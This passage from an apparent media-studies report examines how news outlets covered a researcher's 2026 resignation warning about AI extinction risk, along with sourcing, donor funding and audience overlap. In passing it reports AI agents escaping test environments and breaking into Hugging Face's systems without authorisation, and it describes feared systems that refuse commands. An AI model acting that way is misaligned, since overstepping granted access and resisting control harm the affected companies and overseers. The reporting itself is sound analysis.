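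Ramkumar quoted Coxon at length, then Altman and Pachocki, and a phrase from a researcher who had left Anthropic earlier in the year. All four worked at OpenAI or Anthropic or had done so recently. In the story, no outside scientist assessed the warning and nobody disputed it. Vicsek and colleagues had found that sources with a stake in the subject usually appeared in favourable stories, but here people from the companies raised the alarm. The story covered the dangers of loss of control and cyberattacks but left out lost jobs and discrimination.

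*Fortune* took several approaches on the same day, 10 September. Besides Lichtenberg's article, it published a commentary by its AI reporter, Forlini, who complained that Coxon had offered no proof and no advice (*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, 2026). It also carried the Associated Press report under the headline *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Associated Press readers learned different things depending on when their news site had copied the story. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), on the website of the Minnesota public radio network MPR News, is a version from the afternoon of 9 September. It covers the resignation, the summer's security incidents and the competition between the companies. The version in *Fortune* the next morning adds that two current Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon, and that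 sceptics see the companies' talk of danger as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. Readers of the earlier version therefore missed both the best support for the warning and the main reason to doubt it. Neither version gives the 10% estimate.

### The technology press

Technology sites had the same facts but disagreed about how seriously to take them. On The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) began with Coxon but gave more weight to Hubinger's reply. Stanciuc argued that the reply exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap", because everyone involved seems to believe in the danger, yet each thinks that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less worried. The article also corrected the oversimplified claim that Coxon had dismissed the companies' safety work as fake, explaining that Coxon considered it inadequate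 to the pressure on it.

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mostly jokes about Coxon's sudden fame. It recommends reading his most frightening sentence by a campfire with a flashlight under one's chin, and reports that he had scared the singer Sheryl Crow. It also makes the fair point that Coxon had revealed no secrets and that the industry's leaders had said similar things before. Although Gizmodo is a technology site, the article includes very little about the technology. It mentions the models' escapes from their test environments in passing but doesn't explain how they happened.

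The trade publication eWeek took a graver tone. The headline of *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) includes the phrase "Crunch Time for Humanity", from Coxon's interview with *Wired*.

### Christian publications

Three Protestant publications discussed extinction directly. Evangelicals Now, a British newspaper, opened its 15 September report by asking whether AI could end humanity. Its reporter, Milla Ling-Davies, summarised Amodei's essay, including its warnings about biological weapons and a swarm of agents that might take over the internet within a year. She also reported that 70 British MPs and peers wanted an international ban on superintelligence.

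Ling-Davies then asked five Christian scientists and thinkers for their views, and several were sceptical. Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky. The research scientist John Wyatt thought extinction "overblown", but expected AI agents to be capable of catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially when malicious people control them. David Watts, a biophysicist, called the idea that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on a materialist worldview. The other two compared AI to the Tower of Babel.

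A small religious newspaper published more outside opinion, and more doubt, than *The Wall Street Journal* did in its first story. This is partly because Ramkumar was breaking the news, while Ling-Davies had a week to call people.

*What are the odds you should worry about AI?* (Monte, 2026), a column in Baptist News Global, addresses readers who distrust prophecies of doom and calls their suspicion "a form of stewardship". It sets the 10% estimate beside a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Monte then uses the parable of the shepherd who leaves 99 sheep to look for one, because one "is not a rounding error", to argue for taking a modest probability seriously.

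In "AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth" (*Christianity Today*), Moore (2026) asked why no one cares that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control.

### Who gave the 10% estimate

The estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction comes from a post on X by Hubinger, who was leading alignment science at Anthropic at the time. Stanciuc quotes Hubinger as writing that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and then adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Coxon's best-known sentence is about other people's belief that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and includes no odds.

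Several outlets confused the two men or left the source unnamed.

| Source | Whom it credits | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanciuc | Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Yes |
| Fox LA | Hubinger, lead for alignment science at Anthropic | Yes |
| Evangelicals Now | "a top AI researcher at Anthropic" | Yes, but unnamed |
| Monte | A safety researcher "still inside" one of the companies | Yes, but unnamed |
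| ABC's David Muir, as quoted by Fox News | "a former AI researcher" | No |
| Briefly News | A "former Anthropic employee" in the headline, Hubinger in the text | Right person, wrong status |

The two Christian publications were therefore right, and ABC's anchor was wrong if Fox News quoted the broadcast accurately. Muir, or whoever wrote the script, probably mixed up Hubinger with Coxon, who had left. *Shut It Down*, from the South African site Briefly News, contains a similar mistake even though it quotes Hubinger by name. Fox LA, a local television station in Los Angeles, got it right in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

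This mistake changes how an audience might judge the number. It came from the person whose job was to solve the problem, who added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. It could sound like a grievance, or like the honesty of someone with nothing left to lose, if the audience thought it came from a former employee.

The period changed as well. Ten years from September 2026 is September 2036, while "the end of the decade" is about 2030. paddo quotes Hubinger correctly but summarises the estimate as "over 10% this decade", which shortens the period by more than half. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes the post too, but first mentions the chance of AI "killing humans", a much weaker claim than killing all of them.

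Outlook India and GDN Online both reported that Hubinger also considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about future systems that improve themselves. Without that detail, a reader could easily think the 10% referred to the chatbots people already use. GDN Online also pointed out that Hubinger had not explained how AI might wipe out humanity. His figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases, because there are none.

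### What outlets made of Coxon

Outlets also differed on how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had been there for four months (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). In its headline on the Associated Press story, *Fortune* wrote that he resigned over "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", although the article correctly gives the three years as his total at two companies. paddo cites another report that he joined only in July, which would mean he was there for about two months.

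The word "whistleblower" in the Axios headline suggests someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing. In the interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. In a *Time* interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said no single breakthrough had made him leave. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, objected in Forlini's commentary that Coxon was revealing nothing that wasn't already public, which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

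Reports on Coxon's finances left out different facts. He resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising that company's value. He kept equity in OpenAI, as Axios reported. Forlini counted the lost Anthropic shares in Coxon's favour but didn't mention his OpenAI equity, which readers weighing his motives would want to know about.

The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The figure on X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. News outlets also disagreed about whether Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced his bill to pause AI development. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had introduced it the week before, while the later Associated Press story said he would do so soon.

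### One episode as evidence of divided coverage

During these two weeks, all four kinds of outlet carried the same central warning. This counts against a strict version of the claim that each kind reports its own part of AI risk. The coverage differed in whether it also included a sceptical scientist, a share price, a joke or a verse of scripture.

But outlets are especially likely to cover a story this big in similar ways. They may have much less in common in an ordinary week, with no viral post for everyone to react to. The examples also mix news reports with opinion columns, and they show only that an evangelical newspaper can be more sceptical than a business daily. The polls taken that month are better evidence of whether people became more frightened.

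### Marketing, panic and missing answers

Commentators attacked the coverage almost as soon as it began. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of spreading the industry's marketing. Bode argues that talk of doom makes software seem more capable than it is, distances executives from their own bad choices, and distracts from pollution, harm to workers and the automation of systems that already treat people badly. Bode also argues that news organisations like such stories because they attract readers without challenging anyone powerful.

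Other writers make parts of the same case. In his *Irish Times* column *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) connects apocalyptic ideas with hype and the industry's pursuit of investment. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong, and that working there makes them less reliable commentators.

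Bode's point about missing harms is well supported, at least for some of the most prominent reports. *The Wall Street Journal*'s first story, both versions of the Associated Press report and the Gizmodo article do not mention pollution or discrimination. Only a count of that month's articles could show whether outlets published less about those harms than usual.

Some people who take the danger more seriously also complained about the lack of evidence. Forlini wanted to see emails, screenshots or specific decisions, and quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

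Bode is less convincing about what the warning was. He describes Coxon's main concern as software that "has gone sentient". In *The Wall Street Journal*, Coxon talked about systems that improve themselves until they can refuse commands, which they could do without feeling anything. Bode also calls Coxon an unreliable narrator for praising Trump on Fox News as a potential dealmaker and agreeing that doomsday scenarios about global warming were "overplayed". This might be reason to distrust Coxon's judgement, but Hubinger and Pachocki had reached their views independently of his.

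The marketing charge is harder to settle. Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt" and could point to the shares he had lost. Hubinger admitted that his employer had no plan, which would not help sell most products. A sceptic can answer that a company about to sell shares may benefit if people think its technology is powerful enough to end the world. The statements are consistent with both explanations, so they can't establish the motive.

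Bonilla, one of the conservative critics, accused the media of campaigning for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them, often to keep out competitors. Bode, whose politics are very different, also expects the panic to produce protectionist laws. This suspicion fits Amodei's proposal better than Coxon's. The head of a leading company may well gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, but Coxon's ban on improving models would stop the leading companies too.

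The Fox News column complained that broadcasters were offering "Forecasts, not facts". But it also reported that Tyrangiel described the attack on Hugging Face, which had already happened. Not all Fox coverage took this position. Fox News had Coxon on as a guest, and Fox LA reported Hubinger's estimate without editorializing.

The media critic Jeff Jarvis objected that reporters had ignored the movement behind the warnings. According to paddo, sceptics online noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. They also asked who pays for fellowships in safety advocacy. paddo regards the timing as an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it, and finds the claims about money thin, though nobody had answered them. Readers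 would have understood the episode better if more reporters had explained these connections. But a warning can be true even if its publicity was organised, and the publicity doesn't explain why Anthropic's own staff agreed.

Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, also in *The Irish Times*, found that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". Forlini had the same reaction after a friend, an arts reporter, asked what to do about the coming apocalypse. Coxon appealed mainly to other researchers, urging them to call for different conditions, but Forlini overstates the gap by suggesting that Coxon proposed nothing to lawmakers. He had raised the idea of a temporary ban in his posts, and he told *The Wall Street Journal* that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. The proposal lacked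 detail, but Forlini's commentary doesn't mention it at all.

In the headline, Moore responds to the suspicion about motives by arguing that the people who run AI companies may seem awful and still be telling the truth. Ball would give their word less weight because of where they work. Both can be right, because a conflict of interest is a reason to ask for better evidence but doesn't prove the claim false. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence of that kind, because it happened to an outside company. Many more steps separate that attack from human extinction, and most of these reports skipped them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) at least tried to fill them in by explaining two broad paths that worry experts.

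## How sources, funding and newsroom practice shape the stories

Reporters who covered Jacob Coxon's resignation started from the same posts but wrote very different articles. Part of the difference comes from newsroom routine, including which desk gets the story, whom the reporter can reach, and how many hours are left before the deadline. Critics also suspect that money influences coverage. Some point to the AI companies that pay publishers for their articles, others to donors who fear advanced AI and pay reporters to cover it. Researchers know a fair amount about the routines but almost nothing about whether the money changes what people read.

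### From an event to a headline

News outlets usually cover AI in response to outside events. *Navigating the AI Hype* (Kuai, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Chinese journalists, who said they mostly wrote about AI when something happened, such as a summit, a product launch, a case of misuse or a new regulation, and rarely as a subject in its own right. Coverage in Brazil also surges around events, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024).

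Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, thinks news coverage lacks follow-up reporting. In Straight Arrow's July 2026 article *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, she says reporters have often moved on by the time anyone could know whether a product worked. This habit probably leads to more coverage of sudden harms than slow ones, since nobody announces slow harms, such as the gradual loss of junior jobs, to the press.

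Outlets still resemble each other at this stage, because they all receive the same announcements and their reporters read the same social media. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* told Straight Arrow about a "swarming effect", in which journalists feel the whole world is discussing something because everyone in their own feed is. This would help explain why Coxon's warning reached all four kinds of outlet within days.

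Coverage starts to differ when an editor chooses who writes the story. A story about a model escaping its test environment will probably go to the technology or business desk, which write for different readers. A religion reporter may not cover it unless a church leader comments. Of the 18 people Kuai interviewed, those on technology and business beats focused more on AI's technical and industrial development, though only two had technology as their main beat.

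Specialists used to be scarce even at the largest newspapers. In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), Cade Metz says he was "essentially the only reporter covering this stuff" at *The New York Times* when ChatGPT appeared. Since then, he says, AI has become part of everyone's beat. Education reporters now write about chatbots in schools and court reporters write about copyright, so a single newspaper can divide the subject among its desks much as different outlets do.

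Many of these reporters are learning on the job. Fermiano and Goerg (2025), in *From Hype to Reality*, surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries for the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds and trains reporters. When asked what hindered in-depth AI reporting in their region, 53% chose a lack of training in how to hold AI's makers and users to account, and 51% chose a poor grasp of basic concepts. Difficulty getting data or sources was chosen by 34%, and too much hype by only 18%.

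The same journalists mostly learned about AI from other journalists. News sites were a main source for 63% of them, academic journals for 49% and the technology industry's public relations for 31%. Later stories can therefore repeat an angle or a mistake from an early one. But the journalists volunteered for the survey, and half had never written about AI. The Pulitzer Center also offers the kind of training that they said was missing, so it stood to benefit from that finding.

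Deadlines further narrow journalists' choice of sources. British technology journalists interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a study with data up to September 2019, said that finding a new expert takes time and may produce nothing usable, so they went back to people who had given them good quotes before. Some said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, but others strongly denied doing this. A tabloid reporter described taking quotes from other outlets' articles and rewriting the text around them, and called this "bridging the line with stealing".

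Haste can also produce shallow criticism. One of the 12 AI specialists whom Fermiano and Goerg interviewed gets calls from reporters who know they should worry about a technology but have no time to find out why. The specialist paraphrased their question as "Can you just quickly tell me why this thing is bad?"

Sometimes a reporter consults several experts and they disagree. A journalist at a Chinese national broadcaster told Kuai that some experts at AI forums say the technology is not yet a threat, while others want safety rules immediately. Unable to tell who was right, the newsroom might leave out some of these views, especially any that seemed "overly radical". An editor who did this would probably have cut the estimated 10% chance of extinction that led American broadcasts in September 2026. Chinese journalists also cover AI as a political assignment, and one told Kuai that reports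 lean positive because AI is "a new productive force". Their reasons for leaving out such views may therefore not apply elsewhere.

The headline is written last, often by an editor who had no part in the reporting. Headlines also differ between outlets that print the same text, as they did with the wire stories on the encyclical and on Coxon. Tabloid and online reporters told the Reuters Institute that they had to meet traffic targets, and frightening stories seem to attract readers. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, mentions a pair of *Guardian* articles from 2023 on the best and worst that AI could bring. Their author said that the article on the worst cases had drawn five times as many readers. This is only one example, but an editor who sees such figures every day has a reason to choose the more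 frightening headline.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from journalists' accounts of their own work. Kuai's interviewees described their work as critical and balanced, but a researcher watching them might have seen something else. The larger newsroom studies examine the use of AI to produce news. Felix Simon's report for the Columbia Journalism Review draws on 134 interviews at 35 news organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany. Nadja Schaetz and Anna Schjøtt Hansen observed people at work, but on an Associated Press project to bring AI tools to local newsrooms, as Cho explains in *Q&A with Nadja Schaetz*. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of reporters covering AI risk.

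### Whom the experts work for

Researchers at the Reuters Institute counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 49 with ties to industry made up 16% of the group but received 64.8% of the mentions, about nine times as many per person as the others. More than half of the academics had never appeared in the news, and the researchers found no statistical link between how often other scientists cited someone and how often reporters mentioned them.

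Good company press offices may explain the result, but the researchers point out that fame could also come first, because technology companies hire academics who are already well known. The sample covers only academics, so it leaves out company executives, who appear in the news far more than most professors do.

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Reporters tended to call industry insiders "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and people from outside the industry mostly appeared as sceptics. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles. The figure also includes people whom reporters had to quote because the story was about their company, rather than for their judgement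 of the technology.

By contrast, German newspapers and magazines quoted speakers from business about as often as speakers from science when covering text-generating AI. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, examined 905 articles that ten of these publications ran between November 2022 and April 2024. In the 1,247 cases in which an article quoted someone on the subject, 30.07% of the speakers came from business and 29.83% from science.

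Lüders and colleagues then classified speakers by the kind of knowledge they contributed and found a less even split. Among those classed as experts, 41% had practical skill in building AI, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. About 25% assessed its ethics or social effects, and only 20% could explain from research how the technology works and where it fails. German coverage therefore included as many scientists as businesspeople, but twice as many people who build AI as people who study how it works. The coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the experts, so these percentages are rough.

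Independent technical experts are scarce, and a reporter with none to call can't check either the praise for AI or the warnings that it could kill everyone. People from the same few companies now supply much of the praise and, as in *The Wall Street Journal*'s first story on Coxon, many of the warnings.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) covers 74 debate articles on AI published in the Swedish press after ChatGPT's release, 31 of them by academics. Academics wrote many of the articles about long-term risk, but no computer scientist wrote one. Politicians and representatives of non-profit organisations never raised long-term risk. The numbers are small, and opinion pages reflect who chose to write as well as whom editors chose to print.

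Different kinds of outlets also rely on different sources. Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists about extinction, and the Associated Press went to employees of AI companies. These choices make the coverage differ even when reporters ask the same question.

### Donors who pay for AI reporting

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a non-profit that pays early-career reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. Its main fellowship lasts 12 months, according to its donation page. Fellows have worked at general, business and technology outlets, including *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge, the *Los Angeles Times* and NBC News.

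Much of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's money comes from people worried about catastrophic risk. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists donors including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The center said on its fundraising page that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match other donations up to $200,000. The center also publishes *Transformer*, a newsletter about AI, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder and promises editorial independence from all its funders.

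In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. Tani (2025) revealed in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained to NBC about the funding behind the story. Tarbell had paid the reporter, and one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the article. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

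Readers should have had that information from the start, though it doesn't show that anything in the story was wrong. According to Tani, OpenAI did not object to the reporting itself. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates donors from fellows' work, and people at three host companies said their own editors supervised the fellows. In a statement in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the center said it chooses fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI rather than ideology.

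Tani found that fellows had written some stories favourable to AI and others critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor itself had briefly taken a fellow. A specialist in the ethics of non-profit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

Donors could affect coverage without giving orders. If a fellowship gives a newsroom an extra AI reporter at little cost, the newsroom will probably publish more about AI. A reporter who applied because advanced AI seemed important may also pick different stories from a colleague who came from the labour desk. Comparing fellows' articles with those of staff reporters on the same desk, or with the outlet's coverage before the fellow arrived, could test this. No such comparison seems to exist, so the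 evidence shows a conflict of interest but not whether it has changed coverage.

Similar questions apply to organisations closer to AI ethics. The Pulitzer Center funds and trains reporters through its AI Accountability Network. In the Center's report, Fermiano and Goerg cite several experts who consider a focus on existential risk one of journalists' misconceptions, because it overshadows biased algorithms and poor working conditions. A reporter's idea of which harms deserve a story could therefore depend partly on who trained them, though no study has tested this either.

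### Licences, lawsuits and a talk show

Publishers have much larger sums at stake. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023, and the *Financial Times* and the owners of *The Wall Street Journal* and *Wired* made agreements with the company in 2024. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission. Some publishers have both sued AI companies and made deals with them. The *Times* later licensed its work to Amazon, and the *Journal*'s publisher sued the AI search company Perplexity.

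A licensing deal with an AI company, or a lawsuit against one, gives a publisher a reason to shade its coverage. A licence is worth more while the AI company prospers, and a plaintiff might want the defendant to look reckless. Professional bodies have ties to AI companies too. The Online News Association has run a programme on AI in journalism with Microsoft since 2024, according to The Objective. For the Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero*, researchers interviewed publishers about their dealings with technology companies, whose financial support had been sporadic and came with conditions. That gives editors a reason to worry about dependence, but it doesn't show whether articles changed.

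The timing of some studies gives a little indirect evidence about whether licences and lawsuits affect coverage. Vicsek and colleagues found the *Journal* more favourable to AI than the *Times* in 2021 and 2022, well before either the licence or the lawsuit, so neither can have caused that gap. In the articles Barakat studied, from the first three months after the *Times* sued, two thirds of the people quoted still came from the technology industry. The lawsuit evidently didn't stop reporters from quoting the industry, but it could have affected the tone of the articles, which Barakat didn't measure. Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would follow many publishers before and after they signed or sued, alongside others that did neither.

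AI companies can also buy an outlet. On 2 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had acquired TBPN, a daily talk show about technology and business popular in Silicon Valley. OpenAI promises that TBPN will choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. It also places the show in its strategy department, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, and says the team will help with communications and marketing.

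Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to shape public conversation about AI. Sam Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us". But according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*, TBPN was going to wind down its advertising business, which would leave it more dependent on OpenAI. This is the most direct conflict of interest among these arrangements, because the hosts work for a company they cover and help to promote it. There is no evidence yet that the sale has changed the show's coverage, but it would be among the easiest arrangements to study, since broadcasts from before and after the sale could show whether the guests and questions changed.

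### Do reporters repeat what companies say?

Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* makes a careful case for the claim in its title. He directed the Reuters Institute when it found that industry led British coverage of AI in 2018, and he also cites research from elsewhere. A Canadian team found few critical voices in Canada's established media. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that most described coverage as largely positive about AI and framed in economic terms. On this view, coverage can be uncritical without reporters being lazy or corrupt, because companies decide when there is news, employ the most quotable experts, and hold the information needed to check their claims.

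Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who also works in public relations, is harsher. He told *The Objective* that AI companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you" and that good reporters see through their marketing. Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI for *The Atlantic*, thinks reporters should take company leaders at their word more often. When Dario Amodei predicts that half of white-collar jobs will disappear by 2030, Sun says, "he isn't making it up as a marketing claim", though he may be wrong.

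They disagree less than they seem to, because a forecast needs the same checking whether it is sincere or cynical. The complaint also applies to frightening predictions like Amodei's, not just to cheerful stories, because a reporter who prints one without asking for evidence is still repeating a company's claim.

In the press's defense, quoting a claim isn't endorsing it, and both Vicsek and colleagues and the University of Manchester researchers rejected the charge that coverage hypes AI. Many of the studies Nielsen relies on also predate ChatGPT. The evidence therefore supports criticism of the press's sourcing better than criticism of its tone.

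### Do reporters leave out who is behind the warnings?

Weiss-Blatt has nearly the opposite complaint. In her Freethink essay, she argues that when reporters quote warnings of an AI catastrophe, they rarely mention the two overlapping movements that developed and financed the idea, effective altruism and the rationality movement. The rationality movement tries to improve people's reasoning and grew up around the online forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Weiss-Blatt names three main funders: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a former billionaire and convicted felon. She credits them with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk.

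Her point applies to shared ideas as well as shared money. If a reporter quotes a campaign group, a researcher at an AI company and a think tank, all warning of extinction, a reader will probably count three independent sources. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if all three learned the argument from the same forum and two of them share a donor. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that a substantial fraction of Anthropic's leadership reads or writes there. In September 2026, many people took the support of Coxon's colleagues as confirmation from inside the industry. The colleagues knew things that outsiders don't, but they may also have shared Coxon's assumptions before any of them saw the evidence.

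There are good replies to Weiss-Blatt's argument. People can belong to a movement because its arguments persuaded them. She found little in-depth reporting on the movements, but she doesn't count how often articles leave them out, and by 2025 Politico had run a series of critical stories about Open Philanthropy. Her description of a press full of doom stories also fits the spring of 2023 better than the longer period that Allaham and colleagues studied, when few articles mentioned existential risk.

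Weiss-Blatt applies the demand unevenly too. She wants reporters to ask who is warning, which ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. These are sensible questions, but they apply equally to a venture capitalist who dismisses the danger. She mentions flaws in the optimists' promises but sets them aside because, she argues, optimists build things while those who expect doom try to stop them. Reporters would serve readers better by disclosing the interests of both groups. A clause is often enough, such as "whose institute gets most of its money from" a named donor, or "who owns shares in" a named company.

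Both criticisms can be true of the same article. If a reporter quotes an AI company's researcher on extinction without including an outside expert or any background, the article relies on industry and also fails to mention a movement.

### Remedies

Reporters have plenty of advice on covering AI. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a checklist of eighteen pitfalls, based on more than 50 articles from major outlets. They warned against illustrating stories with robots, reusing companies' promotional terms, treating company spokespeople as neutral, and presenting a system's limitations as merely the opinion of "skeptics". Barakat found *The New York Times* still doing the last of these more than a year later.

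Parts of the checklist are out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan also warned, fairly, against unjustified claims about future progress, but a reporter who cut every bold forecast in 2022 would have left readers badly prepared for the next four years. The checklist is better for catching exaggeration about current products than for judging warnings about future ones.

In September 2026, the Associated Press advised journalists against humanlike language, saying that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It told them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Anika Collier Navaroli took up the issue the next month in the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. She argues that stories about agents "going rogue" adopt the companies' vocabulary and help them avoid responsibility for what they built. She compares this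 to describing a child in her family as having "escaped containment" for getting onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after working out that the password was a surname and a room number.

"Rogue AI attacks company" leaves out whose AI it was. Navaroli's phrase, "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face", names the developer but could suggest that OpenAI meant to do it. Safety researchers worry about such incidents because a system did something its developer hadn't intended, just as the child at the hotel got past a barrier in a way no adult had planned. A reporter can name the developer and show that the break-in was unintended by writing that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without authorisation. This wording is longer than "went rogue", which is a drawback in a headline.

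Weiss-Blatt also asks reporters to avoid describing AI in human terms, give context about who is issuing warnings, stop presenting a choice between utopia and apocalypse, and favor sources who offer evidence over the loudest voices. The Society of Professional Journalists is revising its code of ethics for the first time since 2014, and The Objective expects AI to be part of the discussion. For now, reporters on the AI beat mostly set their own standards, and they differ even on where to work. Sun wants more of them in San Francisco, near the companies, while Metz, who lives there, recommends travelling to places where people see the technology differently.

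The journalists in Fermiano and Goerg's survey seemed to want training more than any other remedy. Ed-tech, court and religion reporters could all benefit from enough technical knowledge to question a press release. But the survey doesn't show whether training works, because it didn't compare the stories of journalists who had taken a course with those of journalists who hadn't.

Coverage first divides between specialist desks, and joint reporting would address that. The Associated Press did something like this with the papal encyclical. Kaitlyn Huamani, who later profiled Anthropic for the agency, shared the byline with its Vatican correspondent, Nicole Winfield, and their story covered both church doctrine and the Vatican's dealings with the AI industry. But two reporters cost more than one, and a small religious paper may have no technology desk.

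None of these remedies seems to have been tested in a controlled experiment. The closest evidence is the link Vicsek and colleagues found between sourcing and tone, which doesn't prove that changing the sources would change the tone. An editor with a large staff could test a checklist or a course by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the reporters and having outsiders compare the two groups' stories without knowing who wrote them.

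## What audience data and opinion polls show

Newsroom habits lead outlets to cover AI differently. Audience records and surveys give some evidence of whether people stay with one kind of outlet and what they believe, but far more of that evidence is about the general public than about readers of business, technology or religious outlets.

### How much audiences overlap

Researchers usually compare the audience overlap between two outlets with the overlap that chance would produce. Suppose 40% of people use outlet A and 25% use outlet B. If using one had nothing to do with using the other, 40% of B's users would also use A:

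expected overlap = 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10% of everyone

An actual overlap of 3% would suggest that A and B attract separate audiences, while 15% would suggest that people who use one are more likely than average to use the other. The largest possible overlap is 25%, when all of B's users also use A.

Webster and Ksiazek (2012), in *The Dynamics of Audience Fragmentation*, used a ratings company's data to measure how much the audiences of 236 American television channels and websites overlapped. They found extremely high overlap, and concluded that people spread their attention over many of the same outlets rather than dividing into isolated groups of loyal users. Fletcher and Nielsen (2017), in *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?*, also found a great deal of overlap among the audiences of print, television and online news outlets in six countries, though less in Denmark and Britain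 than in Spain and the United States. Online audiences were no more fragmented than offline ones.

However, two outlets can share more of their audience than chance predicts simply because some people follow the news and others don't. For example, half the public might follow the news while the other half ignores it. If 80% of the followers use outlet A and 50% use outlet B, and the two choices are unrelated, then A reaches 40% of the whole public and B reaches 25%. Chance would predict that 10% of the public uses both, but 20% does. High overlap is therefore good evidence that people aren't confined to one outlet, but weak evidence that they look for a different view.

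Both studies also predate ChatGPT, and neither measured where people read about AI. Someone who visits both a business site and a general one may read about AI only on the business site.

Overlap is also lopsided when one outlet is much larger than the other, as is usually the case with religious and specialist titles. If a church magazine reaches 2% of adults, a television news programme reaches 40%, and 1% of adults use both, then half of the magazine's readers watch the programme, but only one in 40 of its viewers reads the magazine. Readers of small outlets are therefore less likely to miss part of a story than the large general audience, which rarely sees what the small outlets add. Of the five reports on the papal encyclical, for example, only those from religious outlets mentioned its attack on transhumanism. People who rely on general news would have missed that unless a local station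 ran the Religion News Service story, as Michigan Public did.

Small audiences are also hard to survey. A poll of 2,000 adults would include about 40 readers of that church magazine, and a percentage based on 40 people has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The poll couldn't show whether a third or half of them feared losing their jobs to AI.

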